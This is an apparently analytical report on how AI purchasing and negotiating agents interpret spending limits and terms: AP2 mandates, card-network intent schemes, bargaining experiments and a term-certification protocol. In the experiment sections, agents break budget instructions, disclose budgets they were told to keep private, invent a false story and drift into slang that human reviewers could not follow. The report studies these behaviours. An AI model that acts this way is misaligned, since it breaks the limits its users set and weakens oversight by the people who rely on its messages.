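Anyone who adds a constraint to AP2 has to give it a unique name, a schema and an evaluation algorithm, which is a rule for deciding whether a purchase passes. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the one for amounts. For "up to $500", the agent would write:

```
{
  "type": "payment.amount_range",
  "currency": "USD",
  "max": 50000
}
```

In AP2, this kind of limit is a maximum in cents that applies to the total of the final payment. The monitor would require a payment of 53,232 cents, so the wallet refuses it.

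The currency must also match, so the wallet would reject C$532.32 even though it is worth only about US$373. The user may miss a good offer, but no software has to infer which dollars the user meant.

Other constraints cover the seller and the goods:

| Constraint | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed merchants or payees | The monitor from a listed store | The same monitor from an unlisted store |
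| Line items | One monitor with a listed item number | The same monitor with a cable added |
| Amount range | A total of US$500 or less | A total of US$532.32, or any total in another currency |

None of the standard constraints caps the price of an item. If the user meant the limit to apply to the listed price, the agent would have to convert it into a maximum total. With 8% tax and $15 for shipping, a $500 monitor costs $555, so the agent could set the maximum at $555. But a store that charged no tax and shipped for free could then sell the user a $555 monitor.

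A company could define a new constraint for item prices. Until other companies supported it, their software would have to treat the constraint as failed, and a merchant could then ask the user to approve the purchase directly. This rule avoids the kind of error caused by Knight Capital's reused flag. Mandates also include a version number that software must match exactly, which would have prevented the confusion over the EDI code AT.

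The specification is less clear about units. It defines the maximum in an amount range as a whole number of cents, but its example gives a maximum of 100.50. A programmer who copied the example would write $500 as 500.00, and a wallet that followed the definition would either reject the number or read it as $5. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the programmer followed the definition and the wallet read amounts in dollars, a $500 limit would be written as 50000 and read as $50,000.

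The definition of a budget doesn't specify a unit. Its example is 1000.00, which looks like dollars, but the rule compares the budget with a sum of payments recorded in cents. Two companies could therefore interpret the same budget as limits that differ by a factor of 100. Test payments just below and just above the limit would expose the problem.

### One purchase, several purchases or a monthly total

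An open mandate normally covers a single purchase. The agent may not present another one until it has received a signed rejection, so it can't treat silence as a failed payment the way UBS's systems did with their Facebook orders. Enforcement depends on the agent's own software, because wallets and card networks may reject overlapping payments but don't have to.

To allow repeated purchases, the user adds a recurrence constraint, which sets how often the agent may pay. An amount range still applies to each payment, so a mandate for up to $500 a month for twelve months could cost the user $6,000. A budget instead caps the total of all payments under the mandate.

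The $20,000 restocking limit in the bearings order, monthly to the manufacturer and per shipment to the distributor, shows the difference. Say the distributor ships bearings worth $12,000 and then $9,000 in November, and another $9,000 in December:

| Meaning of $20,000 | AP2 constraint | $12,000 in November | $9,000 in November | $9,000 in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each shipment | Amount range | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
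| All shipments | Budget | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Monthly total | None | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |

AP2 has no standard constraint that expresses what the manufacturer means, because a budget never resets. Setting the recurrence to "monthly" doesn't help, since that allows only one payment a month. The manufacturer would need to sign a new mandate every month, each with a budget of $20,000.

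The word "monthly" also needs a definition. After a payment on January 31, a wallet that counts calendar months would allow the next one on February 1, while a wallet that counts thirty days would not. The rule requires payments to be far enough apart for the chosen frequency but doesn't specify how far. It also leaves unclear whether the payment under review counts toward the maximum number of payments. If a mandate allows twelve payments and the wallet counts only earlier ones, it will approve a thirteenth.

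Raising a limit causes a similar problem. Dakota, a payments company with its own kind of mandate, used to make customers cancel a mandate and create another to change the limit. The new mandate counted spending from zero, so the agent could silently spend the full limit again. Spending now carries over, so an agent that has spent $9,000 of a $10,000 monthly limit has $11,000 left when the customer raises the limit to $20,000, instead of the full $20,000 it would have had before. AP2 tracks a budget by mandate, so a replacement signed mid-month would presumably also count from zero.

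Someone also has to track how much has been spent and how often. According to its documentation, Farigate, a tool that checks AP2 mandates, records budget and recurrence constraints but doesn't yet enforce them. A company that relied on this tool alone could approve a payment that exceeded the budget.

### What the user said and what the user signed

AP2 leaves each shopping agent to turn a request into constraints. In its documentation, one sample user wants to buy shoes once their price falls below $100, and another wants two concert tickets near the stage and will spend no more than $1,000. "Price" suggests what the store lists and "spend" suggests everything the user pays, but the amount range can limit only the total. It also can't specify that the seats must be near the stage. The agent could list acceptable seats by item number, but the tickets may not be on sale yet.

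Before the user approves the mandates, the agent has to repeat back its understanding of the task, which catches some errors. But if the screen shows "Monitor, maximum $500", a user who thinks the limit applies to the listed price will see nothing wrong. The agent may then reject every suitable monitor, and the user won't know why. The screen could make the rule clearer with an example, such as "A $479 monitor with $53.32 in tax and shipping would be refused."

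The text on the screen may also come from somewhere other than the mandate. In one of AP2's examples, the agent sends a wallet one object with the text for the user, which gives the amount as "USD 150.00", and another with the mandate, which gives it as 15000. The amounts match in the example, but in other software they could differ unless the wallet compared them.

The limit's meaning can change again if the shopping agent passes the task to another agent. A general assistant might tell an agent that specializes in electronics that "the budget is $500", and the specialist might take this as the price before tax. AP2 could in principle support passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another, but the current version doesn't include this. The specialist can't use the original mandate either, because it is tied to the assistant's key.

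A valid signature proves that a mandate hasn't changed since it was signed, but the signer isn't always the user. AP2 also allows the agent's provider to sign with its own key after the user has approved, so the merchant and the wallet have to trust the provider's approval process. The specification describes checked mandates as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". Even if a mandate does record what the user saw, the user can read "$500" as the price on the label.

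The constraints still limit the damage. If an attacker tricks the agent, or the agent misreads the request, the wallet should refuse any payment above the maximum the user signed. A user who meant to limit the price but signed a limit on the total has probably lost only some time. The user is worse off if they meant the total and the agent assumes they meant the price, then sets the maximum at $555 when they have $500.

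If a purchase goes wrong, the mandates can be used together as evidence, but AP2 doesn't set rules for resolving the dispute. Some merchants have begun to write their own. Massar's *Agentic Protocol Fragility* reports that the retailer Target's terms treat purchases by a customer's AI agent as authorized by the customer, and state that Target doesn't guarantee that such tools will act as the customer intends. Contract law would determine how much a signed mandate counts against such terms.

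### What the card networks are building

Mastercard developed a related scheme, Verifiable Intent, with Google and contributed it to the FIDO Alliance alongside AP2. Mastercard designed it to work with other payment networks as well as its own. According to the FIDO Alliance, the scheme combines the user's verified identity, the instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction in one tamper-resistant record. The user must confirm the instructions with a biometric check. The project's description, agent-intent's *Verifiable Intent*, lists an amount range among the constraints a user can set, so the agent still has to work out what "up to $500" covers.

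The card networks have also turned to limits that apply to purchases cumulatively. In September, EMVCo (2026), a technical standards body owned by Visa, Mastercard and four other card networks, published a draft framework for card payments by agents. The draft proposes "Intent Services", which would let the companies involved in a payment look up what the user authorized and how purchases so far have affected that authorization.

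PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a user who allows an agent to spend $300 a month on groceries. If the first three purchases cost $70 each, a fourth for $95 brings the total to $305. The card is still valid and the store has done nothing wrong, but the store has no way of knowing about the other purchases. A shared record would solve this if every company reported the same kind of amount. If one store reports prices before tax and another reports the full payment, the total will be wrong.

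EMVCo wants its services to help companies interpret a user's authorization consistently, which would address the problem of meaning more directly than a signature does. But the draft is at an early stage. It imposes no requirements on merchants, according to Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question*, and public comments closed on September 30.

Agents are already shopping while this work continues. According to Birch's *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (2026), Visa announced live purchases by agents in July, and Meta reports that purchases through its Muse agent average more than $200. At that size, tax and shipping can push many purchases over a round-number limit. In a survey reported in PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorize a payment.

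McConvey (2026) reports in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* that Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International are working to make their protocols compatible. Software that translates between their schemes will face the same difficulty as a bridge between UCP and ACP. If one scheme has a maximum for each payment and another has only a budget, a $500 limit could change meaning in translation even though the number stays the same.

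## Experiments with language-model agents that bargain and work together

A user and an agent, or two companies' software systems, can interpret a $500 limit differently, but it is hard to find out how often this happens. Researchers have run thousands of negotiations between language-model agents and counted how often the agents exceeded their budgets, got poor prices or failed to reach a deal. These counts are little help in measuring misreadings, because in most of the experiments one team wrote the instructions for both sides, and in some a single program decided what the two agents had agreed.

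### Haggling over a price

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had language models haggle over cars, electronics and real estate. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the buyer's agent knew its user's budget and only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. Nine models played both roles against each other and themselves, which gave 81 pairings. Each pairing negotiated over 50 products at five budgets, for a total of 20,250 negotiations of up to 30 rounds each. The budgets ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, no acceptable deal existed, so both agents should have walked away.

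The instructions told buyers to accept only deals within budget and sellers to accept nothing below cost. The table shows how often six of the models broke these rules.

| Model | As buyer, over budget | As seller, below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

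No buyer exceeded its budget when that budget was at or above the retail price, but some buyers with the highest budget paid more than the retail price. In the conversations that Zhu and colleagues examined, this often began when the seller asked about the budget. The buyer revealed it, despite instructions to avoid doing so, and the seller raised its price to match. For example, a buyer with $1,200 to spend on a $1,000 laptop might pay $1,150.

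Zhu and colleagues blame unstable decisions and poor instruction-following, and they didn't measure misreading separately. Their design left little room for misreading, because the budget and the price were each a single sum, with no tax, shipping or second purchase to raise doubts about what "up to $500" covers. A third model, GPT-4o, also extracted the latest price from each exchange and classified whether the buyer had accepted. If a buyer wrote "That works for me, let me check" and the seller took this as a yes, the experiment would have recorded only GPT-4o's classification.

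Zhu and colleagues found that some buyers kept bargaining after the seller had stated its lowest price, until the rounds ran out. They conclude that these agents had become fixated on getting a discount, but the buyers could also have misread the seller. People who say "$900 is my final price" often have a lower one in mind, so a buyer's agent could reasonably take the sentence as a bargaining move. The number of deadlocks doesn't show which explanation is right.

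The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably break budgets less often.

### Real goods and simulated markets

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bargained over employees' real belongings. Claude, the company's model, interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each employee received $100. Their agents then posted offers and haggled in Slack, a workplace messaging service, without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two each participant had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

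In the run that counted, which used only Opus agents, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods. Across the four runs, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did, and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which are substantial differences given the median price of $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

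The people with weaker agents mostly didn't notice the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results of their Haiku run. User satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that an agent served its user well, and it would be equally weak evidence that two agents had understood a deal the same way.

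Anthropic does not report comparing what the two sides thought they had agreed to. Some odd results had causes other than mismatched meanings. One agent bought a snowboard identical to the one its owner already had, after an interview that gave it little information. Another agent invented a story about moving house while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog.

Conditions were also easier than in trade between companies. One company had set up every agent, and the participants were colleagues who could look at a used lamp or bike when they met. Even if all 186 deals had gone perfectly, the true failure rate for deals of this kind could be as high as 1.6%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a company that places 10,000 orders a year would have about 160 failures.

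Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market in which agents for synthetic customers and businesses search, ask questions, negotiate and pay. Microsoft used it to study how much such a market benefits its users and how vulnerable it is to manipulation and bias. A customer's agent can end up with the wrong goods because it was manipulated, or because it and an honest seller's agent mean different things by "in stock". A measure of the customers' gains would not distinguish between these causes.

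### Agreements that a program missed

In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) designed bargaining message formats that fit inside A2A tasks, with MCP tools for sending the messages. Two agents had to divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. One agent valued each unit of A at 2 points and each unit of B at 1, and the other had the opposite values. If each agent took all of the good it valued more, they would earn 400 points together, while an equal split of both goods would earn 300.

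The agents bargained in free conversation, in the fixed formats, or in the fixed formats with a program that blocked rule-breaking messages. Albayaydh and Zhao ran each version 30 times with each of two Llama models.

| Model | Conversation | Runs with an agreement | Average share of the 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free | 90% | 67.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed formats | 100% | 75.8% |
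| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed formats and checks | 100% | 78.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed formats | 100% | 83.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed formats and checks | 100% | 82.8% |

The experiment exposed errors in how software interpreted the agents' messages, though it didn't measure whether the agents misunderstood each other. To score the free conversations, the software searched for the word ACCEPT on a line of its own. Albayaydh and Zhao read the three conversations it had marked as failures for the smaller model and found that two contained agreements. In one, an agent had written "60 units of A and 40 units of B is the agreed-upon allocation" without using the required word. In the other, ACCEPT shared a line with the figures. Only the third showed real confusion, with an agent making a new offer and accepting it in the same message. An earlier version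 of the software had counted agreements in just 70% of runs.

This is the reverse of mistaking an EDI acknowledgement for a promise. It suggests some caution about published failure rates, because a scoring program can itself cause failures.

The scoring could also hide failures. Taken alone, the sentence about 60 and 40 units doesn't specify who gets them. The paper's sample code takes the division from one message and gives the other agent whatever is left. If both agents expected 60 units of A, the program would still record a consistent deal. The audit covered only the conversations marked as failures, so it would have missed a meaning mismatch recorded as an agreement.

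### The same rules, two models

Albayaydh and Zhao also ran an auction that comes close to a test of whether two models interpret a text alike. Three bidders each had a private value for an item. The highest bidder won but paid only the second-highest bid, so no bidder could gain by bidding anything but its true value. In all 30 runs with each model, the item went to the bidder that valued it most. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was the bidder's true value of 90 every time, while the smaller model's ranged from 75 to 100 and was 90 only once.

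The two models acted differently under the same rules, but the winner's name didn't show the difference. The smaller model may have misunderstood the payment rule, or understood it and tried to pay less anyway, and the bids alone can't show which. Albayaydh and Zhao warn that if a company changes its agent's model without retesting it, the agent could negotiate differently and the protocol would show no sign of the change.

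Researchers could run a similar comparison on a contract term by giving several models the clause "The vendor pays for the return of defective parts", along with the facts of the bearings order, and asking who pays. They would then rephrase the question, for example as "Does the distributor owe anything for returns?" If two models give different answers, companies that use them have a potential mismatch before they exchange a message. If one model changes its answer when the wording changes, its counterparty can't rely on either answer.

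### What counts of failures leave out

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, March 2025) classifies the failures of agents that work together. For the first version, human experts examined five systems on 150 tasks, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). The data have since grown to 1,642 recorded runs from seven systems, and a language model now applies the labels, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). The systems include AutoGen, ChatDev and CrewAI, which let a developer assign roles such as programmer and reviewer to several agents.

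The classification has 14 kinds of failure in three groups: system design, checking of the finished task, and "inter-agent misalignment". *ToMAS* (2026) explains the last group as failures to track, interpret or respond to other agents' roles, knowledge or intentions. That sounds close to a meaning mismatch, but the group is broad. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the classification to its own agents and reported a share of 32.3% for this group, made up as follows:

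| Failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| An agent's actions contradict its stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| An agent drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| An agent goes ahead despite an ambiguity instead of asking | 6.8% |
| An agent restarts the conversation for no good reason | 2.2% |
| An agent ignores what another agent has told it | 1.9% |
| An agent withholds relevant information | 0.8% |

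Only the failure to ask for clarification resembles a misreading, and it accounts for about a fifth of the group. Whoever labels a run can identify this failure only if they notice the ambiguity, which isn't visible in the bearings order because the logs match.

These agents also shared one designer, who could quickly rewrite both sets of instructions if a programming agent and a reviewing agent interpreted "finished" differently. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' view that better models will not be enough, because even capable individuals fail in a badly organized group, but when agents from two companies trade, nobody has the authority to reorganize the group.

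A newer classification, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), focuses on communication but covers only multi-round conversations that ended in a wrong answer. It therefore excludes exchanges in which both agents report success.

### Phrases that outsiders can't follow

Agents that talk to each other for long enough can also create new meanings. Emergence, an AI company in New York, put 80 agents into eight simulated towns for 16 days, according to the commentary blog SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026). The agents held jobs, voted, earned money and built up reputations. Seven towns each ran on a single model, from Anthropic, Google, xAI, OpenAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral, and the eighth mixed them. Nobody told the agents to coin phrases or rewarded them for it, but phrases spread:

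| Phrase | Agents | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "name-first" | Claude | Putting one's own name to a claim and taking responsibility for it |
| "clean null" | OpenAI's model | A confirmed absence of any signal, which counts as evidence |
| "forge-smith" | DeepSeek | An agent that builds tools for others |
| "cold read" | Mixed town | A check by someone with no stake in the result |

The agents in the mixed town used "cold read" 1,472 times. SmarterArticles reports that in the first days, human reviewers could not follow about 55% of the Gemini agents' messages, about half of those from OpenAI's model, over 40% of Claude's and about 20% of DeepSeek's. The Qwen and Mistral agents' messages remained mostly readable. Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) puts the overall share of unreadable messages at up to half.

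These percentages measure what people could follow, not what the agents understood. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, cautions that the agents have not been shown to invent a whole language or to hide anything on purpose. Emergence ran each town only once, so chance may explain some of the differences between models. According to Downes (2026), in *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow*, the agents used less slang in the one town that mixed different models. Trade between companies might also reduce slang, though one town is weak evidence for this.

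In an earlier experiment, in 2017, Facebook researchers trained chatbots to bargain over books, hats and balls. The chatbots drifted into a shorthand because nothing in the training rewarded proper English (Fortune, 2026). The Emergence agents had no such training during the experiment and developed their phrases through conversation alone.

Familiar words with local meanings are probably more dangerous in a transaction than strange phrases, because an agent that receives "clean null" from a supplier can ask what it means. Baronchelli describes agents in OpenAI's evaluations that found a shared message board and used it to coordinate, with words such as HOLD, STOP and "owner" coming to affect what they did. Suppose the distributor's agents use "hold" to mean "reserve for a customer", while the manufacturer's agents use it to mean "stop the shipment". Both would read "Hold 500 bearings" as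 plain English and have no obvious reason to ask what it meant.

Separate groups of agents develop different conventions. In an experiment described by City St George's, a university in London, agents in groups of 24 to 200 met in random pairs and tried to choose the same name from a list. The groups settled on shared conventions even though no agent could see its whole group. A larger study, *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (Baronchelli, 2026), tracked the names that agents coined in more than 2.5 million messages. Few names spread, and adoption was highest near the agent that had coined them. In follow-up experiments, independent groups settled on different conventions.

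A company whose agents talk mostly to each other might therefore come to use terms differently from its suppliers without anyone deciding to change a definition. This would matter less if the agents returned to standard English with outsiders, as people usually do when they drop office slang. Deleting the agents' memory between orders would also limit the drift, but they would forget what they had learned about each supplier.

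### Planting a difference on purpose

None of these experiments gave two companies' agents different definitions of the same word and measured the damage. Kondylidis and colleagues could measure misreading directly in their signalling game, but it had only lights and switches. The bearings order suggests a test closer to business:

1. The researchers write a private handbook for each company's agent. In half of the runs, both handbooks define "approved" as closing the deal. In the other half, the distributor's handbook defines it as a passed credit check. Everything else stays the same.
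2. The agents negotiate, and no third model judges the result. Each agent acts in its own company's simulated software. The distributor's agent reserves bearings or doesn't, and the manufacturer's agent books the assembly line or keeps looking for a supplier.
3. Before either agent learns the outcome, the researchers ask each one privately what the distributor must deliver by November 16. They ask in several different wordings.
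4. The simulation runs forward to that date and adds up both companies' costs.

Suppose the distributor has only 200 bearings. If both agents use the same definition, the distributor's agent checks the stock and declines the order. The manufacturer then buys from another supplier at $15.50 each instead of $14.50, paying $500 more in total. If the definitions differ and neither agent notices, the assembly line stands idle for a day, at an assumed cost of $10,000. The mismatch therefore costs the manufacturer an additional $9,500. If the agents missed it in 50 of 200 runs, the average loss would be $2,375 per order.

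Comparing the two halves would largely remove the effect of weak bargaining, which should be about the same in both. The private questions would help identify cases where an agent ignored its instructions. If the distributor's agent correctly states that its company owes 500 bearings but reserves none, it has understood the deal and failed to act on it. In a misreading, the two agents would give different answers, and each would act consistently with its own.

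The experiment would need more runs than Albayaydh and Zhao's. Distinguishing a 10% failure rate from a 20% one with reasonable reliability takes about 200 runs in each half, and 30 would be far too few. Testing "approved", "vendor" and "limit", with the same model on both sides and with different models, would take 2,400 runs, about an eighth as many as in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. Microsoft designed its marketplace for others to extend, so it might serve as a starting point. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) introduces GlossoGen, a platform for studying how agents' communication changes. It might suit a longer version of the experiment in which the definitions drift apart by themselves.

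Even a large experiment of this kind would measure only how often agents miss differences that researchers have planted. To estimate how often real orders go wrong, researchers would also need to know how often trading partners' definitions differ, and they would have to compare internal handbooks that companies rarely publish. For example, if 5% of orders contained such a difference and agents missed it in a quarter of those orders, about 12 in every 1,000 orders would go ahead with the buyer and seller understanding the terms differently.

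## Certifying shared terms by testing both agents

Before they place an order, two companies can test whether their agents understand "approved" in the same way. They describe the same situations to both agents, ask each one whether the word applies, and compare the answers. Schoenegger and colleagues developed a protocol based on this idea in February 2026. Terms on which the agents rarely contradict each other enter a certified vocabulary, and the agents may use only those terms for decisions that need agreement. They can still use other words for exploration and low-stakes messages.

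### Quine's stimulus meaning

The idea comes from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who in 1960 imagined a translator among speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The translator guesses that it means "rabbit" and tests the guess by pointing at other things and asking "Gavagai?" The speaker says yes to another rabbit and no to an owl, which supports the guess. Quine called the pattern of situations that prompt a yes or a no the word's stimulus meaning. Unlike FIPA's definitions, stimulus meaning depends only on observable answers, so it suits companies that can't inspect each other's software.

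Quine also argued that matching answers don't settle what a word refers to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* retells his example, in which a second translator takes "gavagai" to mean "undetached rabbit-part" rather than "rabbit". Whenever a rabbit is present, so are its parts, so pointing can't show which translator is right.

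Agents' words can differ in the same way if the test never separates the two meanings. Suppose the distributor has promised delivery on every test order with good credit. "The credit is good" and "the deal is closed" would then produce identical answers. An order can pass a credit check without becoming a deal, so testing one such order is enough to separate the two meanings.

### From answers to a certificate

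The protocol works as follows for each term:

1. The companies choose a set of events, such as descriptions of orders, and give each a public identifier.
2. Each agent answers whether the term applies to each event. It can assent, dissent or stay neutral. A public record, which nobody can alter afterward, stores every answer.
3. The protocol counts the eligible comparisons, meaning the events on which both agents took a position. If one assented and the other dissented, that is a contradiction.
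4. It calculates coverage, which is the number of eligible comparisons divided by the number of events on which at least one agent took a position.
5. It estimates how high the true contradiction rate could plausibly be. The term passes if this upper bound is no higher than a chosen threshold and coverage is high enough.

Suppose at least one agent takes a position on 90 events, both do so on 72, and they contradict each other twice. Coverage is 80% (72 of 90) and the observed contradiction rate is 2.8% (2 of 72). But with only 72 comparisons, the true rate could be as high as 8.1%, so the term fails at a threshold of 5%. An outside auditor could repeat this calculation from the public record.

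Neutral answers weaken the test because they never count as contradictions. Schoenegger and colleagues required only 10% coverage in their simulations. At that level, a term would pass even if one agent stayed neutral on 468 of 520 events while the other took a position on all 520, as long as the two agreed on the remaining 52. A company that wanted a certificate for "approved" should require much higher coverage.

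### How many comparisons a term needs

The protocol calculates the upper bound with a formula by the statistician Edwin Wilson:

```
u = [ p + z²/2k + z × √( p(1 − p)/k + z²/4k² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/k )
```

Here *k* is the number of eligible comparisons, *p* is the share that were contradictions, and *z* is 1.645 for 95% confidence. With no contradictions, the formula simplifies to z²/(k + z²). The minimum for a result under a 5% threshold is then 52 comparisons, which give 2.706/54.706, or 4.95%, while 51 give 5.04%. One contradiction raises the minimum to 87.

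Schoenegger and colleagues suggest a threshold of 2% to 5% for safety-critical uses and 10% to 20% for exploratory ones. A stricter threshold requires more comparisons. Certifying a term takes 133 comparisons without a contradiction at 2% and 25 at 10%.

They state that a certified term's true contradiction rate is within the threshold with a probability of at least 95%. This is only approximately right at the minimum sample sizes. A term whose true rate is just above 5% should fail, but it has a 0.95⁵², or 6.9%, chance of producing 52 comparisons with no contradictions, which is more than the 5% the guarantee allows. An exact method avoids this problem. Krishnamoorthy and Peng's *Some Properties of the Exact and Score Methods for Binomial Proportion* gives the method's upper limit after k comparisons with no contradictions as 1 − 0.05^(1/k), which first falls below 5% at 59 comparisons.

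| Contradictions | Comparisons needed (Wilson) | Chance that a term at 5% passes | Comparisons needed (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 6.9% | 59 |
| 1 | 87 | 6.4% | 93 |
| 2 | 118 | 6.2% | 124 |

The shortfall is small and occurs mainly at these minimums. With 86 comparisons, the formula still requires zero mismatches, and a term with a 5% mismatch rate passes only 1.2% of the time. This fits the pattern Liu and Kott found for samples of 30 in *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*. For rare events, Wilson's upper bound is usually conservative, but its coverage occasionally falls below the stated confidence level. The exact method's coverage never does, and it needs only six or seven more comparisons per term, so companies have little reason not to use it.

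A more serious problem is that the 95% describes how often the test catches a bad term, not how many of the terms that pass are good. Suppose two companies test 100 terms with 52 comparisons each. Their agents never contradict each other on ten of the terms and do so 6% of the time on the other 90. All ten good terms pass. Each bad term has a 4% chance of passing, so about four of them pass too. More than a quarter of the certified terms would then have contradiction rates above the threshold.

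The threshold also applies to each term separately. A rule such as "pay an approved order from a vendor within the limit" depends on three certified terms, so the agents could disagree about some part of it in up to 15% of cases.

### What the experiments found

Schoenegger and colleagues first simulated pairs of agents with six color words. Each run had 1,000 events, 400 for the test and 600 for measuring disagreement afterward. The threshold was 5%. In some runs the agents followed identical policies, in some one agent had drifted on some terms, and in others the agents followed random policies.

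| Agents' policies | Disagreement, all terms | Disagreement, certified terms | Terms certified, of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
| Moderate drift | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| Random | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

The remaining 2% comes from the simulation flipping 1% of each agent's positions to imitate the variability of real models. These flips make even identical agents contradict each other about 2% of the time.

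That small amount of noise kept more than a third of the terms out of the vocabulary even when the agents' policies were identical. A term with a true contradiction rate of 2% has only a 35% chance of passing 52 comparisons without a contradiction. To have an 80% chance of passing, it needs about 230 comparisons. Companies that run only the minimum number of comparisons will therefore exclude many terms that their agents use in the same way.

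With random policies, the agents certified no terms in 95 of the 100 runs. This was the right result, since they had no reliable words in common, and it prevented disagreement by leaving them no terms to use. The drop from 40.7% to 1.8% therefore presumably comes from the other five runs. The agents must have certified about four terms in each of those five to average 0.2 across all 100, so their random policies probably happened to be similar in those runs.

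The researchers then tested two versions of Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model with 3 billion parameters, that they had trained to moderate online content. Each version learned from 150 examples with different labels, so that the two would apply the same six words differently. The test used up to 120 events and a threshold of 6%. Only "benign" and "sensitive" passed, with contradiction rates of 0% and 2%. On 50 further events, disagreement was 5.3% across all six words and 2.6% across the two that passed.

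This halving, from 5.3% to 2.6%, is weak evidence. Two words and 50 events give at most 100 comparisons, so 2.6% corresponds to only one or two contradictions. The paper's own formula would give an upper bound of about 7.5% or higher for that result, which is above the initial 5.3%. The threshold also mattered, because at 5%, "sensitive" would have needed at least 118 eligible comparisons out of a possible 120 to be certified. The experiment shows that the procedure runs on real language models and can sort their words, but the size of the benefit remains very uncertain. Today's leading models are also far more capable than a 3-billion-parameter model, and they may differ from each other in other ways.

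The words that failed included "harmful" and "escalate". Two moderation agents that can agree only on "benign" and "sensitive" could approve harmless posts, but they would have no shared word for sending a post to a person. Similarly, a purchasing agent that lost "approved" and kept "invoice" could refer to an invoice but would have no shared word for saying it was approved.

### When meanings drift

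A certificate can go out of date when a company updates its model or changes its instructions. In another simulation, Schoenegger and colleagues introduced drift after 10 of 50 rounds and left the certified vocabulary unchanged. Disagreement on certified terms rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. That average is below the 5% threshold, but if a single term caused the whole increase, its rate would have risen by about ten percentage points.

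The protocol's remedy is to recertify terms by repeating the test at intervals on fresh events and removing any term that fails. In the simulation, this brought disagreement back to about 2%, while the vocabulary shrank from 4.4 terms to 3.5.

Testing on a fixed schedule leaves a gap between a change to an agent and the next test. Companies could narrow it by recording which versions each certificate covers and retesting after every update, but they would have to track versions of the definitions as well as the model. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes an industrial analytics platform in which nothing ensured that agents used the same version of the company's own definitions, so one agent could work from the first version of a list of factory stations while another worked from the second.

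A removed term can return through renegotiation. The agent that took a position on more events is considered more "entrenched", and its interpretation becomes the standard. If the other agent adopts it and the term passes a new test, the companies can use the term again. In the simulation, the vocabulary recovered to 4.0 terms.

Schoenegger and colleagues call this a sketch. Using it between companies raises the question of who has authority to change a term's meaning. If the distributor's agent adopts the manufacturer's meaning of "approved", the distributor may owe bearings it did not owe before. *Semantic Interoperability in Federated Digital Twin Systems* says someone must decide who may propose, approve or revoke such a change, on what evidence and for which model versions. An agent's tendency to answer "yes" or "no" rather than "I can't tell" seems a poor basis for deciding who bears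 the cost.

### Ten test events for "approved"

The manufacturer and the distributor could test "approved" on the ten invented orders below. Each agent reads the facts of each order and says whether the order is approved. The distributor's agent answers "yes" if the customer's credit is good, and the manufacturer's agent answers "yes" if both sides have closed the deal.

| Facts of the order | Distributor's agent | Manufacturer's agent |
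|---|---|---|
| 1. Credit is good, the bearings are reserved, and the distributor has accepted the order | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Credit is good, but nobody has checked the stock or accepted the order | Yes | No |
| 3. Credit is good, but only 200 of 500 bearings are in stock, so the order is on hold | Yes | No |
| 4. The customer failed the credit check, and the distributor has rejected the order | No | No |
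| 5. The customer failed the credit check but paid in advance, and the distributor accepted | No | Yes |
| 6. The order has arrived, but the distributor won't treat credit as good until it runs a check | No | No |
| 7. Credit is good, and the distributor has proposed a later date that the customer hasn't answered | Yes | No |
| 8. The two sides closed the deal yesterday, and the customer's credit was suspended today | No | Yes |
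| 9. Credit is good, but the two sides have called off the deal | Yes | No |
| 10. The credit system is down, but a salesperson has accepted the order | Can't tell | Yes |

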